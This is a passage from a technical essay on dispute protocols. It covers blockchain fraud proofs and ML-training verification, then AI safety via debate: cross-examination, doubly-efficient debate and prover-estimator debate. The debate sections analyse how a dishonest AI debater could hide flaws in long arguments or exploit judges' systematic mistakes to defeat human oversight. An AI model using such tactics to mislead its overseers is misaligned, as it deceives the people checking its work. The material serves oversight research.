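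Much of the delay comes from a precaution against censorship. An attacker might keep Bob's moves off Ethereum, so a player who misses a deadline may be honest. The usual assumption is that an attacker can do this for at most a week in total. *Dave*, Cartesi's newer design, spreads that week over the whole dispute. Assertions compete in small groups, with eight hours of slack per round. Since a week contains 21 periods of eight hours, censorship can make Bob lose only about 21 rounds, and the referee eliminates any assertion that loses more rounds than censorship could cause. In the paper's calculations, 65,536 competing assertions take at most 33 days to settle without censorship, and 4.3 billion take about 43.

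Whether a week is enough depends on the cost of blocking Bob. He needs to post up to about 60 transactions in a BoLD dispute, and a week has about 50,000 blocks. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) estimates that around 1,000 of those blocks come from proposers who use default software to choose transactions. To keep Bob out of one of these blocks, Alice has to fill almost the whole block with transactions that pay higher fees than his. The paper puts the assets at stake on Arbitrum at about $10 billion, so she could afford to spend a lot on fees.

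### How much an honest defender must spend

Alice can also try to bankrupt Bob. If she posts enough false assertions, he may run out of money for bonds and gas before answering them all, even though he would eventually get it back. In the talk *Fraud proofs war*, Donno (2024) says these exhaustion attacks undermine the original hope that one honest challenger would be enough to protect a rollup.

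Designers measure the danger by the ratio of Alice's spending to Bob's. Alvarez and colleagues prove that BoLD can achieve any ratio with a single level of bisection. Each false assertion costs Bob at most a fixed amount in gas, so a ratio of 10 requires a bond of about ten times that amount.

Single-level BoLD requires Bob to hash the machine's state after every step, which takes too much computation for a long run. The version on Arbitrum One therefore uses three levels, with a bond at each. By placing N bonds at one level, Alice can force Bob to place N at the next level down, where she may place none. To keep the ratio constant, each bond has to be several times the one below it. The bonds on Arbitrum One are 3,600, 555 and 79 ETH, so the first is about 6.5 times the second, and the second is about 7 times the third. Arbitrum calculates an overall ratio of 6.46 when gas prices are very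 high. Its FAQ gives 10, apparently from an earlier choice of bonds. A ratio of 1,000 would require a bond of about a million ETH to post an assertion.

At a ratio of 6.46, defending against a $1 billion attack takes about $155 million. The theorem requires only one honest defender, but that defender needs access to this much money.

*Dave* compares what a defender would need if an attacker were willing to lose 3 million ETH. The last column is the attacker's loss divided by the defender's bond and expenses.

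| Design | Defender's bond (ETH) | Defender's expenses (ETH) | Delay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoLD with three levels | 3,600 | 461,539 | 1 week | About 6.5 |
| BoLD with one level | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 week | 750 |
| Dave | 3 | 7 | 5 weeks | 300,000 |
| Cartesi's 2022 design with one level | 1 | 1 | 22 weeks | 1,500,000 |

The two Cartesi designs have no fixed ratio. Bob's costs grow with the logarithm of the number of false assertions, so the ratio improves as the attack gets larger. The second row assumes that BoLD borrows Dave's technique of using a cryptographic proof to check a much larger final step, so that Bob needs to hash far fewer states. In *Fraud Proof Protocols*, Shoup calls it unfair that a blog post by Dave's designers compared Dave only with three-level BoLD. His criticism of the post seems right to me, but the paper's table includes both versions, and the trade-off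 between cost and delay remains.

Optimism's ratio is less certain. *Dave* says that a defender needs at least 51% of what the attacker is willing to lose, which would make the ratio about 2. The same passage gives 13.4% for BoLD, but BoLD's ratio of 6.46 corresponds to 15.5%. Dividing Bob's spending by the two sides' combined spending gives 13.4%. If the 51% was calculated that way too, Bob would have to spend slightly more than Alice. In 2024, Alvarez and colleagues knew of no analysis that established the security of Optimism's protocol.

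These ratios are stricter versions of the requirement that the honest side's work be feasible. The 2025 debate theorem lets Bob do several times as much work as Alice, whereas BoLD requires him to spend much less than she does. Dave comes closer to the 2023 requirement, an absolute limit on the honest side's work, because even an enormous attack barely raises Bob's costs. But all the ratios depend on Bob being able to find the false step by running a program. In the factoring debate, requiring a larger bond from Alice would help Bob only if it deterred her from lying.

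Bitcoin's scripts are too limited for protocols like these. *BATTLE for Bitcoin* (2025) instead proposes that the honest party settle a few disputes, collect the losers' deposits, and use them to fund about twice as many disputes in the next round. If the first round has one dispute, ten rounds are enough to handle 1,023 attackers, and the honest party's own deposit stays the same size.

Some newer projects drop bisection and have Bob refute a false claim with a single cryptographic proof. Coutinho and Teixeira (2025), in *The Interactive Fraud Proof Straw Man*, list several rollups that have adopted this approach and say that Arbitrum has shown interest. They are sceptical of the approach, but they are also two of Dave's three designers and so have a stake in the question.

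### Who checks when nobody cheats

All these protocols assume that somebody honest is checking. Suppose that checking an assertion costs $1 and catching a false one pays $1,000. Checking is worthwhile only if more than one assertion in 1,000 is false. If everyone checks, fraud becomes pointless and rare, so people stop checking, and fraud becomes profitable again. This is called the verifier's dilemma. Arbitrum cites research showing that without a reward for checking, there is no equilibrium in pure strategies, so it is not stable for everyone to check every time.

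Truebit responded by planting errors and rewarding the people who found them. In the example, one planted error per 200 assertions would make each check worth $5 on average. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) instead proposes requiring several chosen parties to submit results, so that none can stay silent. Each must also submit a hash tree of the computation's intermediate states mixed with a private secret, which prevents them from copying one another.

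Arbitrum has no planted errors. It relies on ordinary nodes, which all check assertions by default at no extra cost, and on people with money on the rollup, who want to protect it. It also proposes paying an active proposer about 3% to 4% annual interest on its bond. Offchain Labs has suggested adding "attention challenges" later to reward validators for checking. This may be enough for a rollup, because checking is cheap and automatic, but it would be a weaker safeguard if each check took days of expensive computation.

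### Verde: disputes about machine learning

Training a neural network is a compute-intensive task of that kind. Arun and colleagues built Verde, a dispute protocol for this training, which relies on their software to make chips add numbers in a fixed order.

Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices gives about a million entries, each a sum of 1,024 products. The entries don't depend on one another, so a chip can compute them in any order or at the same time. Only the order of addition within each entry affects the rounding, so the software fixes that order and leaves the rest of the work parallel. For large matrices, this adds roughly 30% to 60% to the running time on the chips tested. For small ones, which leave much of the chip idle, it adds about 200%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model took 126% longer.

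An alternative to fixing the order is to do the arithmetic at higher precision, round the results, and record the rounding decisions that might go either way. This slows training less, but for a model with 1.5 billion parameters it produces about 18 megabytes of records per training step. It also fails if an error spreads beyond the extra digits.

Once Verde has narrowed a dispute between two hired companies to a single operation, they can disagree about it in three ways:

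- **Which operation it is.** The client looks this up in the model's specification.
- **What went into it.** The client checks the inputs against hashes that both companies have already committed to.
- **What came out.** Only here does the client have to run the operation, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Verde's arithmetic library works only at 32-bit precision so far, because chips follow a common standard less consistently at the lower precisions that developers often use to save memory. A smart contract on Ethereum can't easily take the client's place, because Ethereum's machine has no built-in support for floating-point arithmetic. The companies also need to be independent in practice. If they all rent the same data centre, one fault there could give them all the same wrong result, and the client would see no dispute.

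## Questions whose whole argument the debaters can write out

An honest party on a rollup wins because it can run the whole disputed computation. The nearest equivalent in debate is an argument short enough for the debaters to write out. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano concluded that bounded debaters can't be relied on for much beyond such arguments. They wrote that if the debaters run in polynomial time, people can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that a randomised checker can verify.

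They offered this as an analogy, but it follows from the earlier point that a judge can replace an efficient honest Bob by running his program. The same goes for an efficient honest Alice once she has handed over a solution, such as a plan or a proof, so a lone checker can run the two honest programs against each other. If the claim is true and the solution is good, Alice's program usually wins. If the claim is false, Alice's program is just another dishonest opponent, whatever solution it starts from, and Bob's program usually beats it. The checker has read one short proof, tossed some coins and used polynomial time, so the question is in MA. (This assumes that one honest Bob works against every Alice, as the 2023 definition requires.)

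A reader of the 2020 post proposed that both debaters first write out a detailed argument and then quote passages from each other's. Barnes replied that this works and was close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But it takes time proportional to the length of the argument, so with polynomial-time debaters it can only handle problems in MA.

If debaters leave most of an argument unwritten, a false claim can go uncaught even when the argument contains many errors. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a debate about how many numbers in a long range have some property. The debaters can count short ranges exactly. For longer ones they have only a rule of thumb that is right on average, except that they know the exact total for the full range. Suppose Alice overstates that total by 1,000. She estimates each half, then adjusts both estimates so that they sum to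 her false total. On average each half is now 500 too high, and Bob's own estimates are too rough to tell him which half is worse. He picks one at random, and Alice splits it in the same way. After ten splits the expected error is about one, and after 20 Alice's figure is probably correct. If she had to list her count for every short range, Bob could recount them all and catch her.

### Questioning a saved copy

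Barnes and Christiano had hoped for much more than MA. The original proposal reached PSPACE, and they had extended it to NEXP with a rule called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later question the copy, which hasn't seen the debate since that statement, and quote its answers to the judge.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rule with primes. The dishonest debater says that there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the honest debater disputes the first count, the dishonest debater lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the honest debater disputes the second, the dishonest debater lists 5 and 7. So the honest debater first asks a saved copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If it doesn't, the second count is false. If it does, the two ranges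 overlap and the counts don't add up to the total.

The same rule lets debate decide problems beyond PSPACE. In the PSPACE debate, Alice names the state of a machine at the halfway point, which works only if the judge can read a whole state. If a state has 2^100 bits, Alice can only describe it loosely, and her descriptions of the start, middle and end may each fit an enormous number of states. Some possible middle states follow from the start and others lead to the end, but none does both, so Bob can't say which half is false.

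With cross-examination, Bob can ask a copy of Alice, taken from the start of the debate, for a single bit of the state at any step. The copy doesn't know which half is in dispute, so it can't adapt its answer. If Alice's copies answer consistently, she has in effect committed to an exponentially long record, much as a server commits to its data by sending the root of a hash tree. Bob can then steer the debate to a false step. If the copies contradict one another, he shows the judge the contradiction. Because the record can include an exponentially long proof, debate with cross-examination can decide every problem in NEXP.

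Copying a language model is easy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that deleting the later messages from its context has the same effect. For human debaters, Barnes and Christiano used a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

Bob still has to know where the error is in an exponentially long record. Barnes and Christiano never expected debaters to have unlimited computing power, but they hoped that AI systems could represent huge arguments compactly and unpack whichever part the judge needed to see. By the end of 2020 they thought this hope had been too optimistic.

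### Doubly-efficient debate

In a 2023 paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only arguments that the debaters can write out, and study how little human judgement these need. They start from a program of T steps that would settle the question if somebody carried it out faithfully. As in the review of caffeine studies, the program can be a plan in plain English, with some steps that involve asking a person a question. Without a debate, checking the result could take up to T human judgements.

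"Doubly efficient" means that both the honest debater and the judge must be efficient. The honest debater must run in polynomial time. The judge's time may grow only in proportion to the length of the question and of a single query to a person. Ideally, the number of queries should not depend on the length of the program. The dishonest debater can use unlimited computation.

If people always give the same answer to the same question, the rules are nearly the same as in the three-step circuit protocol. Alice writes down the result of every step of the program, including her prediction of each human answer. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, asking a person when the step is a predicted human answer. Alice wins if the step is right.

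If Alice's final answer is false, Bob runs the program himself and names the first entry in her record that differs from his. That entry can't follow from the correct entries before it. If Alice's record is correct, Bob has no wrong entry to name. Each honest debater runs the program about once.

The paper treats the judge's freedom to skip most of the record as part of cross-examination. Without that freedom, the paper uses bisection, and the judge has to read roughly log T complete states of the program, which is slow if the program needs a lot of memory.

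### A contract checked clause by clause

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest legal drafting as an application, because a misplaced comma in a contract can cost millions. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* adds the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted New York laws that gave him far more power than the legislators voting for them realised.

Suppose Alice drafts a supply contract with 400 clauses. The client's program asks five questions about each clause, such as whether it matches the terms the parties agreed to and whether a lawyer would find it clear. At three minutes per question, a lawyer would need 100 hours to answer all 2,000.

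In the debate, Alice writes down all 2,000 answers with the text that supports each one. The parties agreed to fix prices for a year, but she has slipped a phrase into clause 212 that lets the supplier raise them after giving notice. She has to record that clause 212 matches the agreed terms, because otherwise the program would reject the contract. Bob works through the same 2,000 questions, predicts that a lawyer would disagree about clause 212, and names that entry. The lawyer takes three minutes to read the clause and the agreed term, and Alice loses.

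Two clauses can also be fine separately but contradict each other. To catch this, the program could compare every pair of clauses, which adds 79,800 questions. The lawyer still answers only one question, but Alice and Bob now have about 40 times as much work.

The guarantee assumes that the honest debater can predict the lawyer correctly every time. If an honest Alice has a 99.9% chance of predicting each answer correctly, independently of the others, she has only a 14% chance of getting all 2,000 right. A dishonest Bob can name any answer she gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may give the debaters too much power, and leave open whether an approximately correct predictor would be enough.

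### When people disagree

Different people may answer the same question differently, so the second main protocol treats each human answer as random, as if the judge asked a randomly chosen person. This makes the program's output random too. The theorem covers questions for which a faithful run outputs "yes" with probability above two-thirds if the true answer is yes, and below one-third if it is no.

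Now Alice could cheat by choosing the random outcomes, as in the simulation where she reported 20 heads in a row. The protocol prevents this by making the debaters produce the randomness together. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry in the record is a 1, given the entries it depends on.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, using cross-examination so that neither can adapt to the other's choice.
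3. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If the result is no larger than Alice's probability, the entry is 1, and otherwise it is 0.
4. Bob can stop the debate and dispute Alice's probability.

For instance, if the numbers are 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3. If either debater picks at random, every result is equally likely, so the other gains nothing by choosing a particular number.

In the review of caffeine studies, Alice might leave out a study because she predicts that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people. Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to 75%; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record decides the winner.

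**The Lipschitz condition.** Errors in Alice's probabilities may be too small for the judge to detect and still add up over a long program. The theorem therefore requires a limit on how much they can affect the output. A program is K-Lipschitz if changing the probabilities of the human answers by at most some small amount changes the probability of a "yes" output by less than K times that amount.

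A program might ask 1,000 people a question and report the answer of one person picked at random. Shifting everyone's probabilities by 0.1 percentage points then changes the probability of a given result by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. If the program instead reports whether an odd number of people said yes, and everyone's answer was certain before the shift, the same shift cuts the chance of the correct result from 100% to about 57%, and K is about 1,000. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a result this fragile is hardly worth computing, since nobody can measure human opinion that precisely.

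The number of people the judge must ask grows with K². For a program of a million steps, this saves effort only if K is well below 1,000. On their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an informal theorem that omits K and claim a constant number of queries for any problem that a probabilistic algorithm can solve. This is broader than what they proved.

In the version of the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse, the judge settles a disputed step by taking 192d² ln 100 samples, where d is 150K rounded up. Even when K is 1, that is about 20 million human answers. The constants keep the proof simple, and looser ones could probably reduce the number to a few hundred for such a program. Collecting a few hundred answers per debate would still be expensive for training.

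The honest debater wins at least 60% of the time under this protocol. Taking the majority verdict of 101 independent debates raises that to about 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also used the proof assistant Lean to check a version of this theorem with slightly different rules and constants.

### When Alice has to find the solution

So far the client has supplied the program. The client could instead ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and leave Alice to work out how to answer. Alice then starts by writing a solution, which complexity theorists call a witness. In this example, the witness is a plan for the review with a justification of each part. The program now has two instructions: check that every step of the plan and its justification is clearly correct, then carry out the plan. The debate about that program proceeds as before.

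The theorem covers the versions of NP and MA in which the checker can ask people questions, with the Lipschitz condition added for MA. The time limit on the honest debaters applies only once they have the witness. The theorem doesn't cover how Alice finds the witness. If a witness such as a good plan exists but she can't find it, she can't defend the true answer.

The table gives the paper's bounds. S is the memory the program uses, l is the length of one query to a person, and O(...) means the bound omits constant factors.

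| Version | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Queries to people | Honest debater wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human answers, bisection | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) | Always |
| Fixed human answers, full record | O(T log T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always |
| Random human answers | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | At least 60% of the time |
| Witness, fixed human answers | O(T) | O(l log T) | O(1) | Always |
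| Witness, random human answers | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + l log T) | O(K²) | At least 60% of the time |

Some programs that consult people may not need a second debater, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives protocols for a single prover.

### Why Alice can't hide a flaw, and what this costs

Letting Alice choose the argument is safe here because she has to write all of it down before Bob replies, and the judge could test any entry directly. In a recursive debate, it is dangerous because she can pick an argument whose subclaims Bob can't evaluate.

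Alice can't defend the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime by writing out the full trial division, because it would contain about 10^308 results. In the recursive debate, she only had to write the 1,024 splits on the path that Bob chose.

The trick with unrelated statements fails for a different reason. Alice could support the claim that the museum opens on Mondays with a statement about whether it had an even number of visitors last year, and that argument is short enough to write out. But in the program, the judge decides whether each step is clearly correct, and a judge who doesn't know how many visitors there were would say no. Bob can therefore name that step without knowing the number either.

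This protection makes the honest debater's work grow with the size of the full argument in human terms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a large change to a piece of software. The debater who wrote the code would have to document how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any possible criticism in advance. In a recursive debate, the debater would go into detail only where the reviewer objected.

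The extra computation also continues after training, because in the 2023 proposal the debate still runs whenever somebody uses the system. There are no human judges at that stage, and users trust Alice's answer as long as Bob doesn't object. If an AI system can answer a question in one second and the argument that people could check is a million times longer than the system's own computation, Alice needs about 12 days to write it out at the same speed, and Bob needs a similar time to check it.

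This restriction excludes questions whose only human-checkable arguments are exponentially long, such as who wins a long game under perfect play. It also excludes answers that come from a quick heuristic whose explanation is too long to write out. Barnes and Christiano thought that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments that are small enough, or robust enough, to check.

Errors by the human judges are a separate limit. If lawyers consistently misread a certain kind of clause, Alice can exploit this and win by correctly predicting their mistaken answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debate can tolerate a judge who is wrong about some questions. They also ask whether an honest debater could have an efficient strategy without a complete written argument. Prover-estimator debate was a later attempt to provide such a strategy for arguments that tolerate small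 errors.

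## Questions whose arguments tolerate small errors: prover-estimator debate

Doubly-efficient debate protects Bob by making Alice write out her whole argument. Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, returns to recursion, so Alice again expands only one branch of her argument, and it protects Bob by giving him an easier job. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses which one they debate next. She scores by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong, so she gains nothing by hiding a flaw that neither of them can find.

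### One hidden flaw

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 100 subclaims that must all hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Under the naive rules, Bob has to pick one, and he picks wrongly 99 times out of 100.

Under the new rules, the estimator gives each subclaim a 1% chance of being false (1/q for q subclaims). Alice picks a subclaim and says whether his 99% estimate that it is true is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses it otherwise. If she says "too low", she gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the subclaim is true and loses 0.99 in the one case where it is false. Her average gain is exactly zero, and it is also zero if she says "too high".

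Alice would gain on average if she knew more than Bob about where the flaw is. If she could narrow it down to ten subclaims, she could pick one of them, say "too high", and gain 0.09 on average. But if Bob can narrow it down equally well, he gives each of those ten a 90% chance of being true and the others 100%, and her average gain is zero. Bob therefore has to know as much as Alice does about where the flaw is, and she may know nothing about it.

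Bob must also describe how the errors are correlated. If he treated the 100 subclaims as independent, his estimates would imply a 37% chance that the whole claim is true, even though he knows it is false. The rules therefore let his probability for each subclaim depend on the answers to earlier ones, so he can express the belief that exactly one is false.

### The rules

In the 2025 version, the debate runs as follows:

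1. Alice answers the question with yes or no. Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. A random draw turns Bob's probability into a yes or a no. Alice gets a small opening reward if it matches her answer.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
4. Bob states a probability for each subclaim in turn. Random draws with those probabilities give each subclaim an answer, and the agreed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the claim.
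5. Alice gains or loses the difference between the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) and Bob's earlier probability, depending on whether she had the direction right. If she said "about right", she gets nothing.
6. Alice picks a subclaim, and they go back to step 3.
7. At the bottom, the judge answers the last small question, and the judge's answer takes the place of the verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Step 5 stops him from giving a claim one probability and then giving its subclaims probabilities that imply a different one. If he gave the claim 30%, his new estimates imply 80%, and Alice said "too low", she gains 0.5 on average, multiplied by the weight of that round.

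The weights grow every round, by a factor of 32 for a question of about a million bits with the settings used below.

| Stage | Most that Alice can win or lose |
|---|---|
| Opening answer | 1/1,048,576 (win only) |
| First split | 1/32,768 |
| Second split | 1/1,024 |
| Third split | 1/32 |
| Judge's check | 1 |

In the factoring debate, Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob gives this a 0% chance, so she gets no opening reward. When she splits the range of possible factors in half, he says that exactly one half contains a factor and that both are equally likely to. This is consistent with his 0% estimate, so she gains nothing. After ten splits, he is 99.9% sure that the remaining range contains no factor. At the end, the judge finds that the last number doesn't divide RSA-2048, as Bob expected. Alice would win under the naive rules, but in prover-estimator debate she earns practically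 nothing, even though Bob never finds a factor.

### What an honest Alice needs

Bob's new freedom also helps him when he is dishonest. Suppose N is prime and Alice argues that no number in the range divides it. Bob can give the same estimates as before. His doubt about each number is tiny, so the judge's check at the bottom barely penalizes him, and Alice again earns nothing, though this time she is honest. The theorem therefore puts two conditions on an honest argument.

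The first condition is **provability**, which a decomposition has if a single strategy available to Alice correctly answers the question and every subclaim in the tree, down to the leaves. Alice's argument about the prime N is provable because she knows N is prime and can truthfully answer "no factor here" everywhere.

Her argument fails the other condition, **stability**. In the 2025 definition, a decomposition is (ε, ρ)-stable if the probability of the conclusion is within ρε of the truth whenever Bob's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, whatever the answers to the earlier subclaims. Since ρ is less than 1, the error bound must be smaller for the conclusion than for the subclaims. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) explaining the protocol, gives the example of an argument where 90% confidence in each subclaim should produce about 95%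 confidence in the conclusion.

The next table gives results for some simple rules with ρ = 1/2. Every subclaim is true, Bob doubts each one by the amount shown, and his errors are independent. Each entry is his resulting doubt about the conclusion.

| Rule for combining subclaims | 10% doubt about each | 25% doubt about each |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two must hold | 19% | 44% |
| All of five must hold | 41% | 76% |
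| Most of three must hold | 2.8% | 15.6% |
| Most of five must hold | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Most that stability allows | 5% | 12.5% |

Even an argument with only two steps fails if both must hold. If only a majority of the steps must hold, an argument with three steps passes when ε is 10% but not when it is 25%, and an argument with five steps passes at both values.

Stability resembles the Lipschitz condition in doubly-efficient debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend it on similar grounds. Scientists who pool the results of several studies already check for something similar by dropping each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. In software, an honest Alice would supply enough tests that her code probably works even if Bob isn't sure what any single test shows. If she instead puts all the logic into one giant function, Bob can suspect bugs without finding them and give low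 probabilities.

### How honesty wins

Take ε = 1/4 and ρ = 1/2. Alice makes a true claim with a provable, stable argument, and Bob gives the claim a 10% chance. Alice says "too low". If Bob's probabilities for the subclaims are all within 25 percentage points of the truth, stability means answers drawn from them make the claim true at least 87.5% of the time. This contradicts his 10% estimate, so Alice receives the reward.

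To stay consistent, he must be wrong by more than 25 points about at least one subclaim. Alice knows the answers, so she picks the subclaim he is most wrong about, and he faces the same choice again. Either he returns to roughly the truth at some level, or the judge contradicts him at the bottom.

Bob may have won some earlier rounds by being inconsistent in the direction Alice didn't predict. But the weights grow fast enough that Alice always comes out ahead. In the round where Bob returns to the truth, she gains at least 12.5% of that round's weight, and she can have lost at most about 3% of it in all earlier rounds combined.

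### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers questions for which a true "yes" and a true "no" both have arguments of at most about n^c steps, where n is the length of the question and a checker can consult people. As first published, it gives these bounds:

- **Completeness.** If Alice has a decomposition that is provable and stable, one honest strategy earns her at least (1 − ε)/n on average against every Bob, however much computation he uses. If each condition fails on at most a share γ of questions, the guarantee holds on at least a share 1 − 2γ.
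- **Soundness.** For every Alice, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/n + η. P is the share of questions she answers correctly, and η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computation.

Soundness requires neither provability nor stability. When Alice can't find a stable argument for a true answer, the protocol is less useful, but this doesn't give a dishonest Alice a way to win. Alice needs only one stable argument for a true answer, even if most arguments for it are delicate.

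For a million-bit question (n = 10^6) with ε = 5%, an honest Alice earns at least 0.95 millionths, while an Alice who is wrong on 30% of questions earns at most about 0.7 millionths. This gap is of order 1/n, which is small but larger than the 1/n^c gap in a naive recursive debate where Bob guesses at each level. If c = 2, that gap is one in a trillion. Detecting a difference during training would therefore take about n debates instead of n^c.

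Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has worked, since her payoff drops below a known threshold if she lies too often. This holds only if Bob is playing close to his best reply. Against a weak Bob, a dishonest Alice might earn as much as an honest one.

### How Bob keeps up without finding the flaw

The soundness proof uses a concept called indistinguishability, which is defined using tests that require little computation. Each test takes a question, a set of answers to the subclaims and Bob's probabilities, and returns a number between −1 and 1. The test may use Alice's strategy. We average each test's results over many questions, first with the correct answers and then with answers drawn at random from Bob's probabilities. Bob's probabilities are indistinguishable from the truth if the two averages differ by less than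 a small δ for every such test.

In the example with 100 subclaims, one possible test is whether the first subclaim is false. If the flaw is equally likely to be in any subclaim, the first is false 1% of the time in both the correct answers and Bob's draws, so Bob passes. If Alice always puts the flaw first, the first subclaim is false 100% of the time in the correct answers but still 1% of the time in Bob's draws, so he fails. He then needs to change his estimates, but he only has to learn where Alice puts the flaw.

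Alice's decisions in the debate, such as which subclaim to pick and which direction to predict, amount to tests of this kind. If Bob passes them all, she can gain at most about 2δ per round. She also gets the opening reward about as often as her answer is correct, which explains the P/n in the bound.

The proof constructs this Bob step by step. He starts by treating every combination of answers to the q subclaims as equally likely. As long as some test exposes him, he shifts his probabilities in the direction that the test indicates. A standard result about this procedure, online gradient descent, shows that it must stop after about 2^q/δ² shifts. Each shift adjusts the probabilities of 2^q combinations, so the finished Bob has size roughly 2^(2q)/δ².

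Nobody can run this construction, because finding the tests that expose Bob requires the correct answers. The finished Bob doesn't need the answers, since he only applies a fixed list of tests and shifts. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find him. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models on a version of the protocol, and the models didn't settle on honest play.

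The theorem also assumes that Alice can't know anything that Bob has no way of finding out. A reader of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two debaters should be the same model or similar ones, and that Bob should be able to see Alice's context or her internal reasoning. If Alice is a much stronger model, Irving expects her to find arguments that Bob can't defend against.

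### How large Bob has to be

The full bound on the size of Bob's circuit is proportional to q · 2^(2q) · n · d²/η². Each part of the circuit may call Alice's strategy. The theorem sets the width q at about c · (8/ε)^c. A companion theorem says that if training reaches the kind of equilibrium the protocol is designed for, and the conditions on Alice's argument hold almost always, she answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. The table shows the values of these formulas for c = 2, ignoring their hidden constants.

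| | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/40 |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed share of correct answers | More than 0% | More than 90% |
| Subclaims per split, q | 2,048 | 204,800 |
| The factor 2^(2q) in Bob's size | 2^4,096 | 2^409,600 |

The number 2^4,096 has 1,234 digits. It is a constant in the theorem because it doesn't depend on n, but no computer could store a Bob of that size. The guarantee about correct answers is also vacuous at ε = 1/4.

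Bob's size also becomes a problem as n grows, because detecting a gap of order 1/n requires η to be smaller than that gap, and Bob's size then grows at least as fast as n³. If c = 2, the whole argument has only about n² steps, so writing it out and using doubly-efficient debate would take less work. Prover-estimator debate saves work only on arguments longer than about n³ steps, and only once n is large enough to outweigh the constant.

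These are upper bounds from one proof, and a much smaller Bob may be enough. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how small he can be. The theorem is best read as showing that obfuscation can be beaten under some rules. It gives little information about the resources a real system would need.

### The 2026 correction

The theorem as first published contained an error. In a version dated July 23, 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that the error came from the definition of stability. Chen, Li and Xun, who joined the paper as authors, found and fixed it.

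The old definition used conditional probabilities, which are Bob's probabilities for each subclaim given the answers to earlier ones. The new definition uses marginal probabilities, which are his overall probabilities for each subclaim. The difference matters when his errors are correlated. Suppose five true studies support a claim by majority vote, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that all five are wrong and a 90% chance that all five are right. His marginal probability is then 90% for each study and for the conclusion. But if the first study turns out wrong, his conditional probability for the second is 0%, which is off by 100 percentage points. The old definition required his conditional probabilities to be nearly correct after every possible sequence of answers, so it did not cover this case.

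Once we count Bob, we can't guarantee that errors shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. He can always put a 10% chance on some combination of answers that overturns the conclusion, which makes him wrong by at most 10 percentage points about each subclaim and by exactly 10 about the conclusion. So ρ, which had to be below 1 in the old definition, is at least 1 in the new one. It now measures the largest possible ratio of Bob's error about the conclusion to his largest error about a subclaim.

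Suppose 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, and Alice's claim is that most of them do. To overturn it, 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong. Bob can spread his suspicion evenly, but he still has to give each of the 60 a 25% chance of being wrong in order to reject the claim completely. This makes ρ equal to 4, which is also the value in an example about drug studies in the corrected paper. If the claim instead needs all of 100 subclaims to hold, a 1% doubt about each is enough, and ρ is 100. (Li and colleagues show that this number is the same as fractional block sensitivity, which the next section explains.)

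The corrected payoffs follow the same logic. If Bob is completely wrong about the top claim, he must be wrong by at least 1/ρ about some subclaim, by at least 1/ρ² about some claim one level further down, and by at least 1/ρ^d about some claim at the bottom. In the new theorem, the honest payoff is about 1/ρ^(d+1) and the reward gap is of order 1/ρ^d. With 90 subclaims per split, five levels and ρ = 4, the tree has 5.9 billion leaves and the gap is about one in a thousand. If every subclaim has to hold, ρ equals q, and the gap is no larger than Bob's chance of finding a single flaw by guessing.

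Bob's size grew to about q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η². The exponential factor is 2^6,144 for a width q of 2,048, but about 134 million for a width of nine, so the bound is less extreme for arguments that divide each claim into only a few parts.

### Stability through independent evidence

The 2025 version also had a theorem about how stable arguments might arise. The theorem assumed that for every judgement the original argument needs from a person, Alice can find many independent pieces of evidence. Each piece must be very likely to support the correct judgement, whatever the other pieces show. Alice can then replace each judgement with a majority vote. Von Neumann used the same idea in 1956 to build reliable circuits out of unreliable parts.

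The construction takes new votes at every level of the tree, so the amount of evidence multiplies from level to level. With ε = 1/4, c = 2 and a million-bit question, the formula in the proof requires more than 50 million independent pieces of evidence per judgement.

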